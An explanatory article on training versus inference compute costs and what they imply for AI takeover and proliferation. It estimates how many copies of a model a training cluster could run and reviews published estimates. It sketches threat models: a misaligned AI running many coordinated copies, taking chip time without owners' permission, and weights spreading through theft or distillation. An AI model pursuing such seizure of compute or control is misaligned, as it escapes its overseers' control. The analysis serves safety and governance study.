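# How the gap between training and inference cost shapes AI takeover and proliferation scenarios

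## What is the gap between training cost and inference cost?

AI developers pay for computing power once to train a model and again each time someone uses it, which is called inference. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while generating a page of text with it costs a few cents at most. This gap matters for two concerns in AI safety. One is takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers never intended gain control over humanity's future. The other is proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities from the first developers to many other groups.

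### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions, and their values at the end of training are the model's weights. The weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model or change it.

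Training starts with pre-training. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores.

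Inference is simpler than training. A computer passes the text so far through the weights to get one new token, adds it to the text and repeats, without changing the weights. An instance is one set of weights loaded on hardware, and it can serve many separate streams of work at once. Each stream is a copy, roughly comparable to one worker.

### Counting the operations

Computing work comes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, the rate, describes how fast a chip works.) Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

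- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP
- running takes about 2 × N FLOP per token

The 2 arises because each parameter in a typical layer is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Inference consists only of this pass through the network, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes two calculations per layer, each using about as much compute as that layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI trends, sets out this reasoning and calls the result a heuristic that works reasonably well in practice.

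The rule has exceptions. The tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers hold parameters but do no arithmetic. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, adds computation that grows with the length of the text. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for those models N should count only the active ones. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many attempts, so a developer who relies heavily on it uses more computation than the pre-training text alone would suggest.

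Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second without stopping would need about 19,000 years to generate that many.

The break-even point is three times the number of training tokens, whatever the model's size, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. Training a small model on more text widens the gap.

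Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. No real workload reaches the peak. At 30 percent of peak and $2 an hour, the example model costs about $11 million to train, and a million tokens of output cost about 37 cents. Generation tends to use less of a chip's peak speed than training does. If generation reaches only 10 percent of peak, a million tokens cost a little over a dollar, and the break-even point in money falls from 30 trillion tokens to 10 trillion.

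The size of the gap reflects how today's models learn, and a very different kind of AI could have a much smaller one. A person learns by living for a few decades, so a brain's training run amounts to a few decades of inference. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) puts the ratio of training compute to running compute roughly ten million times lower for brains than for language models, and offers no firm explanation. The example above gives a smaller difference, with training equal to 19,000 years of inference for the model and perhaps thirty for a person.

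### What a frontier training run costs now

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some eighty times as much as the example model. It separately estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from the depreciation of purchased chips plus the power bill, and got the same answer. Both calculations could still be wrong, because they rely on the same estimate of how much hardware xAI used and for how long, which Epoch AI pieced together largely from the company's often vague public statements.

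Comparing the FLOP with the chip-hours also provides a check on both figures. Together they imply that the chips ran at about 57 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, almost twice the 30 percent that Epoch AI's older guide recommends assuming for language models. xAI may have run its cluster unusually well or used faster, less precise arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off. It seems fair to treat all these figures as accurate to within a factor of two.

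Other frontier runs have been of a similar size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

The largest training run as of late 2026 is harder to estimate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, and on that trend the largest run would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. No run of that size is publicly known, though outsiders can estimate the compute of only some runs. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training. A larger run also does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

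Older cost figures still circulate but are out of date. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at $40 million. It found that training costs were growing 2.4-fold a year and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Publicly known costs have grown more slowly than projected. In Epoch AI's data to July 2026, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, compared with about eighteen times under the projected growth rate.

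The 2024 study's distinction between the cost of a training run and the cost of buying the chips has dated less than its prices. The $40 million covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, while buying those chips outright cost about $800 million. A developer who can rent hardware, or who has other uses for it afterwards, pays something like the smaller amount, but a group that has to build its own cluster from nothing must pay the larger one.

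The price of the final run also excludes most of the research spending behind it. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs' shares were about 23 and 12 percent. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, even though they differ greatly in size and business model.

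Company-wide bills are larger still. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) cites Anthropic's securities filing, which lists a compute and infrastructure bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about twenty times the estimated price of the Grok 4 run, and it covers serving customers as well as research. So inference is cheap per copy but can still be enormously expensive in total, and the gap does not imply that a company spends more on training than on inference.

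### Four different costs

People arguing about the gap often conflate four things with very different costs: making a model, running it, adapting it, and obtaining it without making it.

To make a model, a developer pays once for the final training run and the experiments used to plan it. A rival who learns from published work, or from the behaviour of the finished product, can skip many of those experiments, which is why Denain and Wu think such a rival might reproduce a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost.

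Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes, so the total compute grows with use. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Adapting a model means changing weights that someone else has already paid to train, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data. The 6 FLOP rule still applies, but to far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens takes a millionth of the compute of the original run, or about $11 of chip time at the rates above. Preparing the data and paying skilled people would cost far more.

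Anyone can get an open-weight model for free without making it, because the developer has published the weights for download. If the weights aren't published, someone can steal them or use distillation, which means training their own model on the original's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities.

Confusing these costs leads to bad arguments. The half-billion-dollar cost of a training run does not by itself keep dangerous AI in a few hands, because a group that can download a model doesn't have to pay for training. Cheap tokens make each copy of a rogue model cheap to run, but somebody still has to supply the chips for all of them, so the number of copies is limited.

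The costs of training and running a model matter most for takeover. A developer who could afford the training run already has the hardware to run a great many copies, and those copies might act together. For proliferation, the most important costs are those of obtaining and adapting a model, because they determine how much a group that could never have trained it must spend to get a version it can use. That amount may not stay high for long, since Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in under a year.

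### Compute overhang

A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is a stock of existing computing hardware that new software could use immediately. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. They worried that chips might keep getting cheaper for decades while nobody knew how to write an intelligent program. When someone finally worked it out, there would already be a huge number of machines ready to run it.

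*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes the argument that it would be safer to invent powerful AI early, while there are fewer chips to run it on. More chips in more hands would make a new AI harder to govern and quicker to disrupt the world. But the essay gives 75 percent odds that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, once the algorithms are good enough. If that is right, the surplus of chips, or overhang, has existed for years and hurrying would not prevent it. The estimate starts from the human brain and assumes algorithms nobody has yet, so it is weak evidence about current frontier models, which need data-centre hardware.

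For these models, the nearest overhang is the training cluster. When training ends, tens of thousands of chips become free to run the finished model. Hardware used by other organizations adds to the overhang. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

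Few of these chips are idle, though. They are already used to answer questions, run experiments and train other models, so a new system could use them only with their owners' permission or by taking computing time without it.

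## How many copies can the training hardware run?

The two rules of thumb for training and inference, together with the length of the training run, determine how many copies of the finished model the training cluster can run.

### The basic formula

If training a model with N parameters on D tokens took T seconds, the hardware performed 6 × N × D / T FLOP of useful work every second. Dividing that by the 2 × N FLOP that each token takes at inference cancels N and leaves:

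- tokens per second = 3 × D / T
- copies = 3 × D / (T × tokens per second per copy)

If the example model from earlier was trained on its 10 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the same hardware could process about 3.9 million tokens a second at inference. That is enough to run about 77,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

The number of copies depends on how much text the developer trained on and how long the training took. Model size does not affect it, for the same reason that it does not affect the break-even point. A developer who halves the training time needs twice the hardware, and can afterwards run twice as many copies.

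The formula assumes that chips do as much useful work per second when running a model as when training it. That assumption is too optimistic for generating text, by a factor that depends on the hardware and on how fast each copy has to run.

### Finnveden's calculation

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a version of this calculation in 2023. His notation differs from that above, with p as the number of parameters, m as the number of training tokens per parameter, and N as the length of the run in seconds. The number of training tokens is then m × p, and the rate is 3mp/N tokens per second.

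This form is useful because m has a standard value. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who follows that rule uses 6 × 20p × p, or 120p², FLOP for training and 2p FLOP for each token at inference. Training compute therefore grows as the square of inference compute per token. With a hundred times the training compute, the developer gets a model ten times larger, which takes ten times as much compute to run. If the training run takes equally long, the cluster is a hundred times more powerful, so it can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old one.

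Finnveden used this to estimate a rough minimum for the number of human-level AIs the world could run. The world's AI chips in 2023 could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and Finnveden assumed that people would want to use at least a quarter of that, 10^21 FLOP/s, to run such a system. If training had taken little compute, each copy would also need little, and this hardware could run a great many copies. If training had needed more than 10^21 FLOP/s for a year, the training cluster alone could run more copies than the minimum. The number of copies is lowest between these two cases, when training takes exactly a year at 10^21 FLOP/s.

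For that case, Finnveden estimated about 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second. These numbers are consistent with a model of about 1.1 × 10^13 parameters, trained on hardware doing useful work at about half its rated speed. The lower bound rises with the square root of the available hardware, so 100 times as many chips would raise it tenfold.

Finnveden listed several reasons to doubt the figure. A quarter is probably too generous, because many of the world's chips have too little memory to run so large a model efficiently. An AI that learned from far less text would need a smaller m, which would lower the floor. If long tasks turn out to need more training data, m would rise. Finnveden limited the run to a year partly because of an estimate that runs longer than 14 or 15 months do worse than runs that start later with better chips and algorithms.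 The essay's larger argument, that AI may become useful through the number of copies while each copy is still mediocre, does not depend on the exact figure.

### Why real hardware falls short

A language model can process thousands of tokens in parallel during training and when reading a user's prompt, because the whole text is already available. It has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The theoretical model in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) suggests that generating text at practical speeds uses only a fifth to a third as much of a chip's arithmetic capacity as reading does.

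The main reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can load data from its memory. To produce one token, the chip has to load all the weights it needs and perform the arithmetic with them. In Erdil's simplest case the slower of the two sets the pace:

- loading time = bytes of weights / memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × N × number of streams / chip speed

An H100 can load at most 3.3 terabytes a second from memory and perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. For a model with 72 billion parameters of one byte each, generating one token takes 22 milliseconds of loading parameters and 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the chip served a single copy, its arithmetic units would be idle over 99 percent of the time.

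Serving many streams together, called batching, fixes most of this, because the chip loads the weights once and uses them for every stream. At about 300 streams, the arithmetic takes as long as the loading. Beyond that point, adding streams slows all of them without making tokens cheaper. In practice, the gains are less than proportional. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost 2.6-fold.

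But three hundred streams do not fit on that chip. Each copy needs working memory, usually called the KV cache, for the text it has read and written so far. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model of the size in the example, needs 328 kilobytes per token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so after loading 72 gigabytes of weights it has room for about 24,000 tokens of context, or 80 tokens for each of 300 streams. Developers get around this by spreading one instance over several chips, which then have to exchange data for every token.

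Batching also helps much less with long contexts, because each copy has to load its own context. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips load 36 gigabytes of context for every token a copy generates. Once more than seven copies share the chips, loading their contexts takes longer than loading the weights. At $2 per chip-hour, loading the context alone costs about $6 per million tokens of output, however many copies run together.

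### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 allows a direct test of the formula because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has published how long the model took to train and how fast it ran in service. DeepSeek released the open-weight model in December 2024, and it is well behind today's best models.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That works out to 1,301 hours, or 54 days. The formula then gives 9.5 million tokens a second for the whole cluster, or about 37,000 per eight-chip machine.

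Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek provide an independent check on the training side. They measured 272.8 billion training tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second, and three times that is again 9.5 million. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter also holds up fairly well. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the rule gives 222 billion FLOP per training token, while Zhao and colleagues put the figure at about 250 billion.

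Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* relays DeepSeek's averages for serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. A machine handling prompts read 73,700 tokens a second, and a machine generating answers produced 14,800. The first number overstates how much the hardware computed, because it includes text that the system had already processed for an earlier request and saved. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the system handled 608 billion input tokens in one day, 342 billion of them from saved text, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Removing the saved share from the reading speed leaves about 32,000 tokens a second that the chips had to compute.

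LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an outside attempt to match these speeds with open-source software on 96 H100s.

| Eight-chip machine | Tokens per second | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, 3 × D / T | 37,000 | 100% |
| DeepSeek's service, reading | 32,000 | 87% |
| DeepSeek's service, generating | 14,800 | 40% |
| Outside test on H100s, reading | 52,300 | 141% |
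| Outside test on H100s, generating | 22,300 | 60% |

Reading comes close to the formula's rate and can exceed it, because training has overheads that inference avoids. In the measurements by Zhao and colleagues, the chips sat idle for about two of the twenty seconds in each training step, waiting for work from other chips. Generation reaches only about half of the formula's rate, and some of that loss looks unavoidable on this hardware. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a rival Chinese model, calculates a theoretical best of 30 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3 with 96 streams per H800, or 25,600 tokens a second per eight-chip machine.

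The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reports that DeepSeek served the models on H800s at the same precision it had used in training, so numerical precision does not distort this comparison.

The daily totals can also be used to estimate the number of copies. The *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) puts the average fleet at 226.75 machines, or 1,814 chips, slightly fewer than the training cluster's 2,048. These chips produced 1.9 million output tokens a second, and each stream ran at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 streams were active at a typical moment. The full training cluster would have supported about 105,000. At the same speed per stream, the formula gives 450,000.

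For this model, the formula's estimate is about four times too high. Slow generation explains part of the difference. The fleet also spent much of its capacity reading prompts, which simple division by output speed doesn't count, and it was serving real customers, whose demand rises and falls during the day. Even so, a hundred thousand copies is a lot for a cluster that cost under $6 million to rent for the whole training run. 智东西 gives the fleet's cost for the day as $87,072, or a little under a dollar per stream.

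But these were mostly ordinary chat requests, and copies working on long projects would need much more memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses unusually little memory for context, at 70 kilobytes per token. Even if all 2,048 chips had 80 gigabytes each and the weights took up no space, they could hold 100,000 tokens of context for each of only about 23,000 copies. A waiting copy's context can be moved to cheaper storage, so this limits the number of copies running at once more than the total number of projects.

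### More copies or faster copies

A cluster's operator can also run fewer copies at higher speed, either by sharing the chips among fewer streams or by splitting the model over more chips so that each has less to load. Both methods leave more of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Splitting the model across more chips speeds up a copy only up to a point, because the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer. Each exchange can take tens of microseconds, even when there is little data to send. Past a certain number of chips, the copy slows down because these exchanges add more time than faster loading saves. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 on H100s reaches a top speed of 215 tokens a second, on 14 chips, if cost is ignored.

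A more sensible compromise in Erdil's model is 54 chips serving 247 streams at 116 tokens a second, for $1.10 per million tokens, which works out to between four and five copies per chip. DeepSeek's real fleet averaged about fifty copies per chip at 21 tokens a second. Making each copy five or six times as fast therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor of roughly eleven. The reduction is probably larger, because DeepSeek's fleet was also processing prompts and Erdil's calculation covers only generation.

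Measurements show how much this depends on the chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis continuously benchmarks DeepSeek R1 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a total throughput of 74 tokens a second per chip when every user gets 50 tokens a second, about a nineteenth of the peak of 1,376 reached when each user's speed doesn't matter. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982, about a third of its peak of 2,965. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, which probably explains much of the difference, though the software setups also differed. For a newer chip, *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779, about a ninth of its peak of 15,868.

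The cost per token rises steeply at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, which compares performance per dollar on shorter prompts, puts H100 costs at $4.18 per million tokens at 68 tokens a second per user, and $15.60 at 99. Each token costs about 3.7 times as much for a 46% increase in speed.

Speculative decoding eases the trade-off between speed and cost per token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps those that pass a statistical test, so the output follows the same probabilities as the large model's own. Erdil finds that this can roughly double the speed at the same cost per token. DeepSeek-V3 has its own drafting module, which guesses one extra token correctly 80 to 90 percent of the time, and Zhao and colleagues report that it makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

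Faster connections between chips may help even more. Zhao and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 67 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3, without drafting, when the chips communicate over the network cards DeepSeek used. Erdil's higher figures assume drafting and a different arrangement of chips. With the much faster links inside Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, Zhao and colleagues' ceiling rises to about 1,200. That figure was untested when they published it, and it leaves out many practical delays.

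The value of faster copies depends on the task. Finnveden points out that a model reads far faster than it writes, so an AI could split into ten copies, have each follow a different line of thought, and then have every copy read all the results almost immediately. This works when the lines of thought are independent. When each step in a long chain of reasoning depends on the previous one, extra copies don't help, and only a faster copy would finish sooner.

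### What changes the number

Developers now train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens for every parameter it uses on a given token. If DeepSeek had followed the Chinchilla rule with the same training compute, it would have trained a model of about 166 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens. If that run had also taken 54 days, the formula would give 2.1 million tokens a second instead of 9.5 million. At a fixed training budget and length of run, the number of copies grows with the square root of the tokens per parameter.

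DeepSeek's newer models were trained on even more tokens per active parameter. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter. The ratio for the smaller V4-Flash is almost 2,500. If a cluster trained V4-Pro in 54 days, the formula would give that cluster a capacity of 21 million tokens a second, more than double the figure for V3.

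Both generations are mixture-of-experts models, in which some parameters are grouped into blocks called experts and each token uses only some of those blocks. This doesn't change the formula, because the number of active parameters cancels just as N did. The design can still raise the number of copies indirectly, because a developer can train a model with fewer active parameters on more tokens using the same compute.

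The hardware still has to hold every expert in memory, whether or not a given token uses it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and does not fit on eight H100s. It also needs much larger batches. Besides one expert that all tokens share, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so a batch of 300 streams gives a typical expert only nine or ten tokens. Keeping the experts as busy as an ordinary model would be with 300 streams takes nearly 10,000. DeepSeek gets closer to this by spreading the experts over many machines and pooling requests.

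Large operators therefore get more copies per chip than small ones. Running a single copy is still quite cheap. Zhao and colleagues mention that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics chip, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. That is close to the speed of one stream in DeepSeek's own service, but each chip there served about fifty streams.

Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer digits. This shrinks the weights, so they load faster, and on many chips it also speeds up the arithmetic. Erdil compares versions of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With 16-bit weights, the best compromise between speed and price is 13 H100s serving 136 streams at 83 tokens a second, for $0.70 per million tokens. With 4-bit weights, it is 4 H100s serving 90 streams at 122 tokens a second, for $0.23 per million. The 4-bit version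 runs roughly twice as many copies per chip, and each copy is almost 50% faster.

Low-precision arithmetic raises the formula's number only when the developer runs the model at lower precision than it used in training. On chips that do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, a model trained at 16 bits and served at 8 could in principle reach 6 × D / T tokens a second. Serving DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits gives no such gain, because DeepSeek already trained it largely at 8 bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts at 4 bits, but the paper *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips compute with these 4-bit weights no faster than with 8-bit ones, so for now the benefit is in memory.

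With a million tokens of text in context, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the context memory of its predecessor, V3.2, and about a quarter of the computation per token. Memory is often the tightest limit for copies doing long tasks, so this saving matters more for them than the extra training data.

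## What do published estimates say about the number of copies?

Published estimates of how many copies of an AI could run at once range from a few hundred thousand to almost two billion. Nearly all divide the available computing power by the amount one copy needs. The estimates differ on which chips to count, how much output equals a person's work, and whether the model could do that work at all.

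### Estimates based on the training run

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published one of the highest early estimates in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He adapted estimates of 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much compute human-level AI will need. At those rates, the compute used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

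The chips used for training could run about 300 million copies of the model at once if training lasted a year, or more than a billion if it lasted 100 days.

Both inputs are far from anything that exists now. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would use 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. With Grok 4's training compute and the same compute per copy, the result falls to about 160,000 copy-years.

Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy also looks low for a language model trained with 10^30 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much training compute would produce a model with about 9 × 10^13 parameters. Generating 50 tokens a second with it would take about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 90 times Karnofsky's figure, which reduces the total to 3.5 million copy-years. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 670 training tokens per active parameter, the total is about 20 million. Karnofsky notes that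 Cotra's central assumptions would give even more than 300 million, but those assumptions rest on the same comparison with the brain.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead started from an existing model, GPT-4. Davidson assumed that OpenAI had trained it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the cluster did about 3 × 10^18 FLOP of useful work a second. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that everything a person writes, says and thinks amounts to 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 copies.

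Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, on the simple assumption that each new model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. OpenAI did not follow this pattern with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, fewer than the roughly 500 billion Davidson attributed to GPT-4.

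Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He tied the number to projected cluster sizes but showed no calculation. By the formula 3 × D / T, running two million copies at 50 tokens a second after a 100-day training run would require training equivalent to about 290 trillion tokens. That is nine times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, though heavy reinforcement learning could account for much of the difference.

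In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would soon run at ten times human speed or more. He counted a company's whole inference fleet, assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat as models improved, and put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, 100 million people produce about 170 million tokens a second. OpenAI's models were probably producing more than that by the autumn of 2025.

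### How many tokens equal a day of human work?

The estimate of OpenAI's output comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an Epoch AI article that converts tokens to workers step by step.

The authors estimate that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s and used about 44 percent of it for inference. If the inference chips run at 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, they can perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

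A separate calculation based on usage gives a similar result. ChatGPT sent roughly 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Adding 25% for software developers who use the model directly brings the total to about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combines the two methods to get a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second.

It is harder to decide how many of those tokens equal one person's working day. Counting only what people say or write would leave out most of their thinking, so Denain and colleagues use an estimated thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

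That estimate assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. A second estimate avoids this assumption by using tasks from METR, a nonprofit that compares AI systems with people on software tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

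Epoch AI combines both approaches and estimates a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The article's abstract gives a higher figure, "tens of millions", which is closer to the thinking-speed method's estimate than to the combined median.

The same conversions apply to a single copy. Running nonstop at 50 tokens a second, a copy generates 4.3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 18 people when converted by thinking speed, and of between half a person and five people when converted by the METR tasks.

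Actual usage suggests that the thinking-speed conversion gives too many copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees used about a million output tokens each per day, assuming 25 tokens of input for every token of output. The thinking-speed conversion, at 240,000 tokens per worker per day, would mean that each employee had four full-time digital colleagues. The task-based conversion gives each employee between an eighth of a colleague and a little over one, which is more plausible.

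But the task-based conversion is also biased, because it comes from software tasks and the number of tokens per hour of human work varies a lot between kinds of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest. An hour's work on the METR tasks costs about $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

An older method divides computing power by an estimate of the brain's computing power, without counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues say this is 500 times smaller than their own estimate, although it is about 70 times smaller than their median of 7 million. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s would raise the brain-based count to about a million. This method is the weakest of the three because nobody knows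 the brain's FLOP/s to within a factor of ten, and a language model needn't use compute as a brain does.

### The *AI 2027* forecast

In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run on 6 percent of its computing capacity. The estimate rises from 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027 to 600,000 in the last, while each copy's speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens a second.

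Dean calculates this from memory size and bandwidth, starting with a hypothetical inference chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can load 720 terabytes a second, about 200 times as much as an H100. The model has 10 trillion parameters and takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for context, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each.

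The weights and contexts total 16 terabytes, which the chip can load 45 times a second. A thousand chips with one instance each therefore run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens a second.

For maximum speed, Dean spreads each instance over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. Each step loads the weights and the ten contexts, 5.3 terabytes in total, and the ten chips together load 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. But the thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies, and their combined output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

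The main forecast falls between these extremes. In early 2027 the company has about 4,000 of the chips for this purpose. If each instance uses four chips and serves 300 copies, Dean's method gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, matching the forecast.

The supplement's summary gives a higher estimate of about a million copies by the end of 2027, each running at 500 words a second, which Dean equates to 50 times human thinking speed. Their total output would be about 2.6 times that of the 600,000 copies in the detailed table. Part of the difference may be because the table gives an average for the quarter, while the summary describes the end of the quarter.

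The early figures have a more serious problem, because Dean's calculation ignores the arithmetic the chips must do. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model writing 230 tokens a second need about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The hardware Dean assigns to them equals 400,000 H100s. Even with 4-bit numbers, which such chips could process at four times the 16-bit rate, the hardware's theoretical peak is 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The copies would need 86 percent of that peak just to write, leaving little for reading.

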